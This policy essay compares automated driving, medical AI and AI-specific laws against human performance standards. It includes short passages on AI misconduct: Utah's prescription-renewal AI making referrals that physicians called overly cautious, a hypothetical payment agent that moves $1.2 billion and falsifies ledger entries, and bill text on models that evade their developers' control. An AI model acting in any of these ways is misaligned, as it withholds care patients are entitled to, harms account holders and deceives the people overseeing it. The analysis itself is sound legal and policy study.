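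Regulation 157 also contains a formula that doesn't mention a driver. The automated car has to avoid a crash if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, the cars are more than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds from colliding, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the threshold is 0.975 seconds, or 7.3 m. If the other car took 0.72 seconds to reach this point after it noticeably began to drift, the model driver's 14.5 m would have shrunk to 9.1 m. The formula is therefore a little stricter than the model driver, though it still would not require the automated car to avoid the car that cut in 10 m ahead.

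All of this depends on the values in the table. Adding a quarter of a second to the reaction time, for example, would excuse crashes at gaps of up to 16.3 m. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman were the first to check the values against what real drivers do in emergencies. They ran the annex's two driver models through 38 near-crash cut-ins from an American study that had filmed ordinary people driving. The real driver avoided a collision in every case.

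The reaction-time model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The annex's other model imitates a defensive driver who eases off early to avoid an emergency. It braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the reaction-time model isn't as competent and careful as it should be, the defensive model is too careful, and both need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation.

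The sample is somewhat biased against the reaction-time model because it excludes every cut-in in which the real driver crashed. But a model that crashes where ordinary people didn't is hard to defend as a benchmark for careful driving. Regulation 185 still lets manufacturers choose a driver model of this kind as their comparator, so an authority should ask whether anyone has tested it against real emergencies.

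### How many miles it takes

Instead of modelling a driver, a regulator could wait and count crashes. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016) why this takes so long for deaths. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that its rate is no worse than *r*, the fleet must drive until that chance is down to 5%, so

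*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a stricter standard raises it further:

| Standard to show | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death |
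|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the average driver | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| At least twice as safe | 0.545 | 550 million | 870 million |
| At least five times as safe | 0.218 | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would also probably fail this test, since it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It would then have to keep driving to prove its safety, and a regulator who insisted on that proof would meanwhile be holding back a car that saves lives.

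Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a tester can get an answer from them sooner. At about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A fleet would be very lucky to drive that far without one, but injuries are common enough that a tester can compare totals instead.

Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. The Department for Transport reports that they had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo made the comparison, matching the human figures to the same cities, road types and kinds of vehicle. The largest improvement was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87 to 99%). By September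 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%.

Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars led to two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 that insurers would expect from human drivers over that distance. Because two is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 99%, but even a 72% reduction would be far better than the average driver's record.

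Waymo supplied the data for all of these comparisons. The human figures also need correcting upward, because the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. The correction makes little difference to a reduction as large as 96% at junctions, which would be about 94% without it.

The comparison so far is with the average driver, but the legal standard is higher. If careful drivers have only half as many serious-injury crashes as average drivers, which is a generous assumption, Waymo's 85% reduction becomes a 70% reduction relative to careful drivers. Waymo has also compared its software more directly with a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the road. In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the model driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions when responding to another driver's mistake, and Waymo's software would have prevented 75%.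 The evidence that Waymo's cars meet the standard in the places where they drive is therefore strong for injuries but much weaker for deaths. Average human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would have shown very little.

New manufacturers have no such record, so regulators are looking for indicators of safety that are available sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has tested measures of risky driving on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Near-crashes are frequent enough to count within weeks. But these measures come from crashes by human drivers, and a car that keeps a safe distance can still fail in ways that a distance measure would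 not detect.

### How safe is safe enough

Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. Their report also discusses the view that all three standards are too low. The commissions left the choice to ministers.

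When the British government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% didn't. Critics said the standard was unambitious for machines that never tire or drink. Manufacturers answered that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and that adopting one would put Britain out of step with the UN rules. They have a point about measurement, since respondents who were asked how an even better driver would behave mostly described a careful and competent one.

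Kalra and Groves made the best-known case for a low standard in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the many scenarios they considered, and hundreds of thousands in some.

Suppose, to simplify, that 40,000 people die on the roads each year and that automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If they are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year, so waiting five years for better cars means 2,000 more deaths. Early release is then the right choice as long as the cars improve at least as quickly on the road as they would have in testing. But suppose that early crashes frighten people, so that the improved cars, now 75% safer, end up with 9% of the driving instead of 10%. They then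 save 300 fewer lives a year, which cancels the benefit of early release within seven years. Kalra and Groves recognised that a public backlash could have this effect. The dispute over how safe the cars must be is therefore partly about how people will react to the first few hundred crashes.

Surveys suggest that people want much more than 10%. In a Chinese survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), respondents wanted automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that many Americans demand very high levels of safety partly because they think they drive better than average, so they see an average machine as worse than themselves. British research by DG Cities found that requiring cars to be safer than careful drivers could significantly increase public support. Participants in the six British workshops were less demanding. They gave the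 careful and competent standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than average.

Regulators can probably learn more from these answers about which early crashes would cause a backlash than about which number to write into law. Proving that a car is five times as safe in terms of deaths would take at least 1.4 billion miles, which no company could drive before getting permission. It seems better to satisfy people who want more safety by granting permission on the careful-driver standard, then applying a stricter check on injuries once the fleet is large.

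### Safer overall, but wrong in strange ways

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An attentive human driver might well have hit her too, but would be unlikely to have driven on without checking where she was.

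A rule based on total crashes would count this as one injury, and a fleet with half as many injuries as human drivers would still pass. The driver model in Regulation 157 covers only whether a person could have avoided the collision, so it would leave out the worst part, which happened afterwards.

Total injuries can also fall while one group is hurt more often. If human drivers in a city injure 900 people in cars and 100 pedestrians a year, replacing them with automated cars that injure 350 and 150 would halve total injuries but raise pedestrian injuries by 50%. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car should have to meet several conditions besides lower overall risk, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving in a way that would count as negligent. Totals also hide differences among human drivers, whose performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.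 RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, told the government that it is unclear how automated cars will compare across these factors.

The British draft goes some way towards this. It calls for manufacturers to build cars that don't disproportionately increase the risk to any group, that behave in ways other road users understand, and that minimise harm when something goes wrong. The Cruise taxi would have failed the last test. But the minister only has to have particular regard to the principles, so a car can fall short of one and still get permission. Under Regulation 185, a bizarre error would count as evidence of unreasonable risk, and the authority would have to decide how much weight to give it.

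An error that no person would make should probably matter most when the fleet has driven few miles. After half a million miles, the crash record contains very little, and a single such error may be the best available sign of a fault that every car in the fleet shares. By 50 million miles, the record already includes the harm from most of the system's common errors of this kind, and banning the car over one of them could put worse drivers back on the road.

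How far an authority can act on that sign depends on whether engineers can find the cause. Some newer systems use one AI model for everything from processing camera images to choosing what the car does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that it can be hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions, to reproduce a failure or to trace its cause after an accident. Japan proposed that the group consider separate requirements for these systems. A manufacturer that can't explain an error will also struggle to show that an update has fixed it. The fleet's crash record from before the update then becomes a less reliable guide to how the cars will drive afterwards.

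## Medicine: approval against clinicians, and negligence once machines do better

Human parity is easier to turn into a statistical test in medicine than on the road, because a regulator can hire competent doctors for the comparison but can't hire the "competent and careful driver". Testers can pay radiologists to read the same scans as an AI system, and the patients' later health often shows who was right. Courts have a harder comparison to make, because negligence law judges doctors by what a competent doctor would have done, even if a machine would have done better.

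### How a non-inferiority test works

To compare a system with clinicians, testers need a reference standard, which is a method for deciding which patients have the disease, such as a biopsy, a panel of specialists or two years of follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system or clinician flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system or clinician clears. Testers need both measures because a system that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

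A weak reference standard limits what the test can show. Suppose testers treat one doctor's opinion as the truth, and that doctor is wrong in 10% of cases. A perfect system would then score 90%, while a system that copied the doctor's answers, mistakes included, would score 100%.

Let *d* be the system's sensitivity minus the clinicians', and let δ be the margin the testers fixed in advance. The testers calculate a 95% confidence interval for *d*, and the system is non-inferior if the lower end is above −δ. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a system that scores 1 point below the clinicians passes if the interval runs from −4 to +2, but fails if a smaller study gives an interval from −9 to +7.

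A system can pass this test even when it is clearly worse than people. For example, an interval from −4.5 to −1.5 is entirely below zero but still within the margin. If regulators compared each new system with the last approved one, four approvals in a row could lower sensitivity from 80% to almost 60%. They can prevent this by always comparing new systems with clinicians.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. The following invented results come from a test on 1,000 people with cancer, 40 of whom have a rare type.

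| | Cases | Found by clinicians | Found by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 960 | 768 (80%) | 816 (85%) |
| Rare type | 40 | 30 (75%) | 10 (25%) |
| All cancers | 1,000 | 798 (79.8%) | 826 (82.6%) |

The system is 2.8 points better overall. If the two sets of results are independent, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +6.2, so the system passes easily. But it misses 30 of the 40 rare cancers, while the clinicians miss only 10. Replacing the clinicians with the system would mean 48 fewer missed common cancers and 20 more missed rare ones. Patients would be worse off overall if missing a rare cancer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as missing a common one.

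Requiring non-inferiority for the rare type as well would address this, but it would take a lot of patients. A system exactly as good as the clinicians would need about 1,200 rare cases in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Since the rare type makes up 4% of all cancers, testers would have to find about 29,000 people with cancer per group. Testers can instead collect rare cases from hospital archives, or a regulator can require a clinician to keep reading the scans too.

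### An eye test and a breast-screening trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in 12 months.

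The trial behind the authorisation had preset goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*). A specialist reading centre set the reference standard by grading a more detailed set of images. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity began at about 82%, so the system would have failed a rule that required the whole interval to be above the 85% goal.

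No clinicians took the test for comparison, so this was not strictly a human-parity trigger. Testing against fixed goals is cheaper, and the goals don't change with the choice of participants. But someone still has to justify the goals, and it is hard to choose sensible ones without knowing how well people do. A sensitivity of 85% is disappointing if the available doctors find 95% of cases and impressive if they find 60%.

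The Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women did have a human comparison group, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system sorted the mammograms by risk, and usually one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, with no more false alarms.

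At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone. A regulator could use the results to justify replacing the second reader for most women, but not removing radiologists altogether.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity was the share of all cancers that screening found, counting both those and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other had 93. Some of the 76 extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. The reduction in interval cancers was about 12%, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That was enough for non-inferiority, but not to show that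 adding AI reduced interval cancers.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The patient photographs the old label or bottle, and the AI checks it against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The state allows this through a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily suspends particular rules so that a company can test a product. The legal question of whether software may do work reserved for licensed people is separate from the question of how well it does that work.

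The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how physicians review the AI's prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10% each month. The aim is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, and one benchmark is how often physicians agree with the AI. But the agreement gives no minimum rate, so officials have to decide what counts as equivalent.

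Utah's second agreement, with the company Legion, does set a minimum. It covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce lists the required agreement rate as over 98% for the first 250 requests and over 99% for the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck and almost no chance of passing the second. But 1,250 requests are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. A dangerous error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 29% chance of not occurring in either stage.

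Doctronic would have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic also reports a rate of 97%, which counts a recommendation as correct if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also checked the approved cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

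The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who called 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's founders say they can tune the system to approve more. That would make the service more convenient, but some of the additional renewals could be unsafe.

Agreement rates have a more basic problem. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with it and still miss whatever its questions had left out. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A better test would have some physicians handle the same requests from the beginning, with the patient's full records.

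State officials answer that many human prescribers don't have full records either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that covering clinicians often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill from their own records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would therefore hold it to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet.

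Utah has chosen actual medical practice as its standard, the equivalent of an average driver, whereas the UN driving rules use a careful driver. Actual practice is a fair comparison if the patient's alternative is a rushed renewal or none at all, and the memorandum estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But it is a poor standard for someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor. The memorandum acknowledges that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

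It also relies on the claim that the list of about 190 drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use, and the memorandum itself recommends laboratory checks for several others. It calls for Doctronic to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and to screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal.

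By then 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had called for the pilot's suspension. Officials refused in April, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Physician review made the pilot safer, but it also meant that the AI had not yet shown it could work without physicians. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the next phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

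Patients made 2,317 requests through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns, both physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures for the state.

Utah expanded the experiment before anyone outside Doctronic had finished checking whether the first system was equivalent to a physician. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state allowed an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test other tools.

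### Judging the machine, then judging people by it

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memorandum, the state called for Doctronic to delete the first clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. Doctronic has insurance meant to hold its AI to a standard comparable to a human clinician's, according to Medical Economics (2026). No court has yet decided whether that is the right standard. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked a court to decide.

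In most countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable professional. Manufacturers often face strict liability, meaning they must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that this difference can discourage people from using safer machines.

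Suppose a hospital's doctors injure 100 patients a year, 30 of them through negligence, and a machine doing the same work would injure 50. The doctors and their insurers pay only for the 30 negligent injuries. If every injury by the machine counts as the result of a defect, its maker pays for all 50, so the machine costs more in compensation even though it injures half as many patients.

Abbott proposes that once a supplier shows its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's conduct as they would a person's. The supplier would then pay only for injuries that a reasonable doctor would have avoided. If there were 15 such injuries, the safer option would also be cheaper. Later, once it is practical to use the machine in place of a person, courts would judge people by what the machine would have done. A doctor who missed a tumour that the machine would have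 found could be liable despite having done as well as any human could.

Abbott's argument has two human-parity triggers. The supplier's liability falls when the machine becomes safer than people, and people's liability rises when the machine is also a practical replacement for them. Abbott's main concern is preventing injuries, and a doctor who can't match the machine can use it or leave the task to it, so the second trigger is less harsh than it seems.

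The proposal works less well for a system with a jagged profile. The system in the earlier cancer example finds more cancers overall but misses most of the rare ones. Abbott's first step has an advantage here, because a court that compared each act with a reasonable doctor's could still compensate patients whose rare cancers the machine missed. In the second step, the court would have to decide whether the machine sets the standard for all cancers or only for the common type. If it chose all cancers, a doctor who missed a rare tumour could argue that the machine would have missed it too. The human standard should therefore rise only for the kinds of case where the machine has proved better.

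### When doctors defer

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) warned that malpractice law could push doctors to rely too much on machines, even without Abbott's proposal. Once machines diagnose a condition better than doctors, using one becomes part of good care, and a doctor who overrules it and is wrong will struggle to defend the decision. Hospitals then have little reason to pay for a human opinion that seldom changes anything. Doctors get less practice, fewer of them learn to make the diagnosis unaided, and eventually nobody can notice when the machine is wrong.

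Suppose a machine is right about 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the doctor is right in only 23% of those disagreements, so a doctor who knows nothing else about the case should go with the machine. But if the doctor always does so, nobody catches the machine's errors in the 4.25% of cases that the doctor alone would have got right. The hospital could catch many of these errors by sending disagreements to a specialist, but only if the doctor still forms an independent opinion.

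Froomkin and colleagues also worried that if machines make most diagnoses, their mistakes could enter the records used to train the next generation of systems. They proposed changing the legal standard so that good care requires meaningful participation by a physician.

Evidence of skill loss has since appeared in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But the drop occurred within months, among doctors who had learned the skill long before AI arrived.

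Losing a skill can be worth it. Doctors already depend on blood tests that they couldn't perform by hand, and few patients would want them to go back. But laboratories check their machines against samples with known values, while a diagnostic AI is usually checked against another diagnosis. Until a disease has a reference standard that doesn't depend on doctors, some people need to stay good at diagnosing it. Hospitals could have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, or set aside some cases for them to read alone. This seems better than requiring a doctor to participate in every decision, because doctors could easily end up signing whatever the machine produces.

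Courts also may not raise the standard as quickly as Froomkin and colleagues feared. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a system that was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests, but in a controlled simulation. A court would want to know whether it also did better with real patients, and whether the doctor could have used it. Courts also tend to follow the profession's own practice, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a younger patient a cheap glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people of that age.

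### Reasonable skill and care in Britain

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of legal experts that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement on harm from AI concludes that English law can largely manage without a special liability regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. According to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, professionals must use reasonable skill and care, and the benchmark is still a competent member of the profession. Professionals are therefore still compared with other people, even where a machine does better.

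But what a competent professional would do can change. A professional could be negligent for choosing an unsuitable AI tool, failing to check its output, or not using AI when a competent colleague would have. The machine's performance matters indirectly, by changing what competent professionals do. A doctor would therefore not become negligent on the day a trial showed that a system outperformed people, though a strict reading of Abbott's second step might lead to that result.

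Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the Bolam test still applies to doctors. Under this test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. So while the profession is divided about an AI tool, both using it and declining to use it could be acceptable. The test also lets a profession delay adopting a better tool. If nearly all radiologists refused a tool that would find more cancers, each could cite the others' refusal as evidence of reasonable practice. But later case law allows judges to reject professional opinion that has no logical basis, so good trial results would make a refusal harder to defend.

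The taskforce also considered who pays when the tool itself is at fault. An AI system is not a person, so a hospital can't be vicariously liable for it as it is for an employee. But an NHS trust can't delegate its duty to its patients, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. An NHS patient therefore doesn't have to work out whether the doctor or the machine made the mistake before deciding whom to sue. In Utah, a patient might have to choose between the developer, the physician who reviewed earlier renewals and the pharmacy.

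## Laws that ask what an act would be if a person had done it

Negligence law compares a professional's work with what a competent colleague would have done. Some newer AI laws apply an equivalent-conduct test, which depends on how the law would treat a single act if a person had done it, regardless of the quality of the work. If a chatbot tells a stranger to stop taking a heart drug, for example, a court would decide whether an unlicensed person who gave the same advice would have broken the law. Nobody has to measure the chatbot's general ability, recruit people for a comparison or combine scores from different tasks.

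### Murder, assault, extortion and theft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from members of both parties with the number H.R. 9925, uses the test in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

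- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if an individual did it, "would constitute murder, assault, extortion, or theft"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill would require large developers to report such risks and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

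California already has a similar clause in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has the same harm thresholds and four crimes, but some of its wording differs.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits the imagined act | "a human" | "an individual" |
| What the act would be | "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" |
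| What is missing | "human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "human oversight or intervention" |
| Help with weapons | "expert-level assistance" | assistance "that is not publicly available" |
| Cyber weapons on the list | No | Yes |

The words "the crime of" might matter a little, because assault is also a civil wrong for which a victim can sue. A court would probably still read the two clauses the same way, since murder is only ever a crime. The two texts differ more on weapons. California's SB 53 uses the term "expert-level", which compares the model's help with a human expert's, but it doesn't define the expert. The federal bill compares the model's help with what the public can already find.

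In both texts, the oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. A hacker who closely supervised a model while it attacked a power grid would therefore seem to fall outside this part of SB 53. The federal bill could still cover the attack under its weapons provision if the model had provided help with a cyber weapon that wasn't publicly available.

### Finding intent in a model

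A killing is generally murder only if the killer meant to kill or seriously injure, or knew that the act endangered life and went ahead anyway. Theft generally requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property. Courts look for these states of mind in people and, through their staff, in companies. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act explains how to find such a state of mind in a model.

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent that handles a bank's payments moves $1.2 billion from other firms' accounts into the bank's own. A court could disregard state of mind and look only at the transfers. Then even an agent that had misread the account numbers would have committed the equivalent of theft. But the list of crimes includes murder and not manslaughter, which differ mainly in state of mind, so disregarding state of mind would erase a distinction that the drafters appear to have chosen.

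If the court instead required proof that the model meant to steal, the developer could argue that software has no intentions, and the clause might never apply. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that, since they wrote the clause for models acting without people.

Under the most workable reading, the test is what a jury would infer about a person who made the same transfers with the same information. Juries can't observe a person's intent directly either, so they rely on signs such as preparation, concealment and persistence after a warning. A clerk who made the transfers because he misread the account numbers would not be a thief, but one who also falsified the ledger to hide them probably would be.

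But these signs are less reliable for a model. A clerk who invents ledger entries is almost certainly hiding something, whereas a language model may invent them because it fills gaps with plausible text. A faulty program could also easily make 10,000 wrong transfers in a minute by accident, which a clerk could not.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to dealing with this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, one version covered cases in which a model caused at least $500 million of damage by autonomously doing something that "would be criminal if done by a human". The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, narrowed the provision to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court can judge gross negligence by how far the conduct fell below what a reasonable person would have done, without deciding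 whether the model had intent.

State of mind seems a poor basis for a law meant to prevent disasters, since 51 deaths are just as serious when nobody intended them. The best defence of the narrower list is that product-safety law already deals with accidents, so a law on frontier models can concentrate on acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. Legislators have also reduced the problem by listing cyberattacks and evading control separately, because neither requires a comparison with a person. But neither text defines "cyberattack", and the word suggests a deliberate act.

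### Work that requires a licence

The test works better for licensing offences because they depend mainly on what someone did and whether they had a licence, and much less on intent.

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) would have barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that, if given by a natural person, would amount to unlicensed practice of a profession such as medicine, law or engineering. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a chatbot should face the same standard as a person who gives medical advice while posing as a doctor. But the bill's text didn't require any pretence, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* pointed out. An owner could have been liable even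 if the chatbot gave sound legal advice and stated clearly that it was a machine.

Senators narrowed the bill in May 2026. Under the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), an operator must not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a practitioner in a way that would break the licensing laws if a natural person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The amendment removed the private lawsuits that the first version allowed. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

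This version also makes the operator's state of mind the relevant one, so a court wouldn't have to find one in the chatbot. It treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practise a profession, but not as knowing what the chatbot has told its users. The attorney general would therefore still have to prove that the operator knowingly permitted the impersonation. The bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and the legislature adjourned that week without passing it.

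California has already banned this kind of pretence in health care. AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends older bans on falsely implying that one holds a health-care licence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bans now apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses terms falsely implying such a licence in its "advertising or functionality". A company therefore can't let its chatbot introduce itself as a doctor, even if it advertises the chatbot honestly.

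Illinois went further in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, make independent decisions or detect emotions. The therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it produces before using it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

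A chatbot that gave excellent therapy and never claimed to be a person would be unlawful in Illinois but not under AB 489. Better results would not make it lawful in Illinois, because the Act contains no performance standard. Utah, by contrast, lets an AI system renew antidepressant prescriptions if physicians agree with it often enough.

The case for a flat ban is that people in distress can't easily judge whether advice is good, and a licence gives them evidence that the adviser is competent. If trials showed a system was as safe and effective as licensed therapists, the ban would be much harder to justify, especially for people who can't get a therapist at all. Illinois would do better to add a route to approval than to wait for the legislature to repeal the ban.

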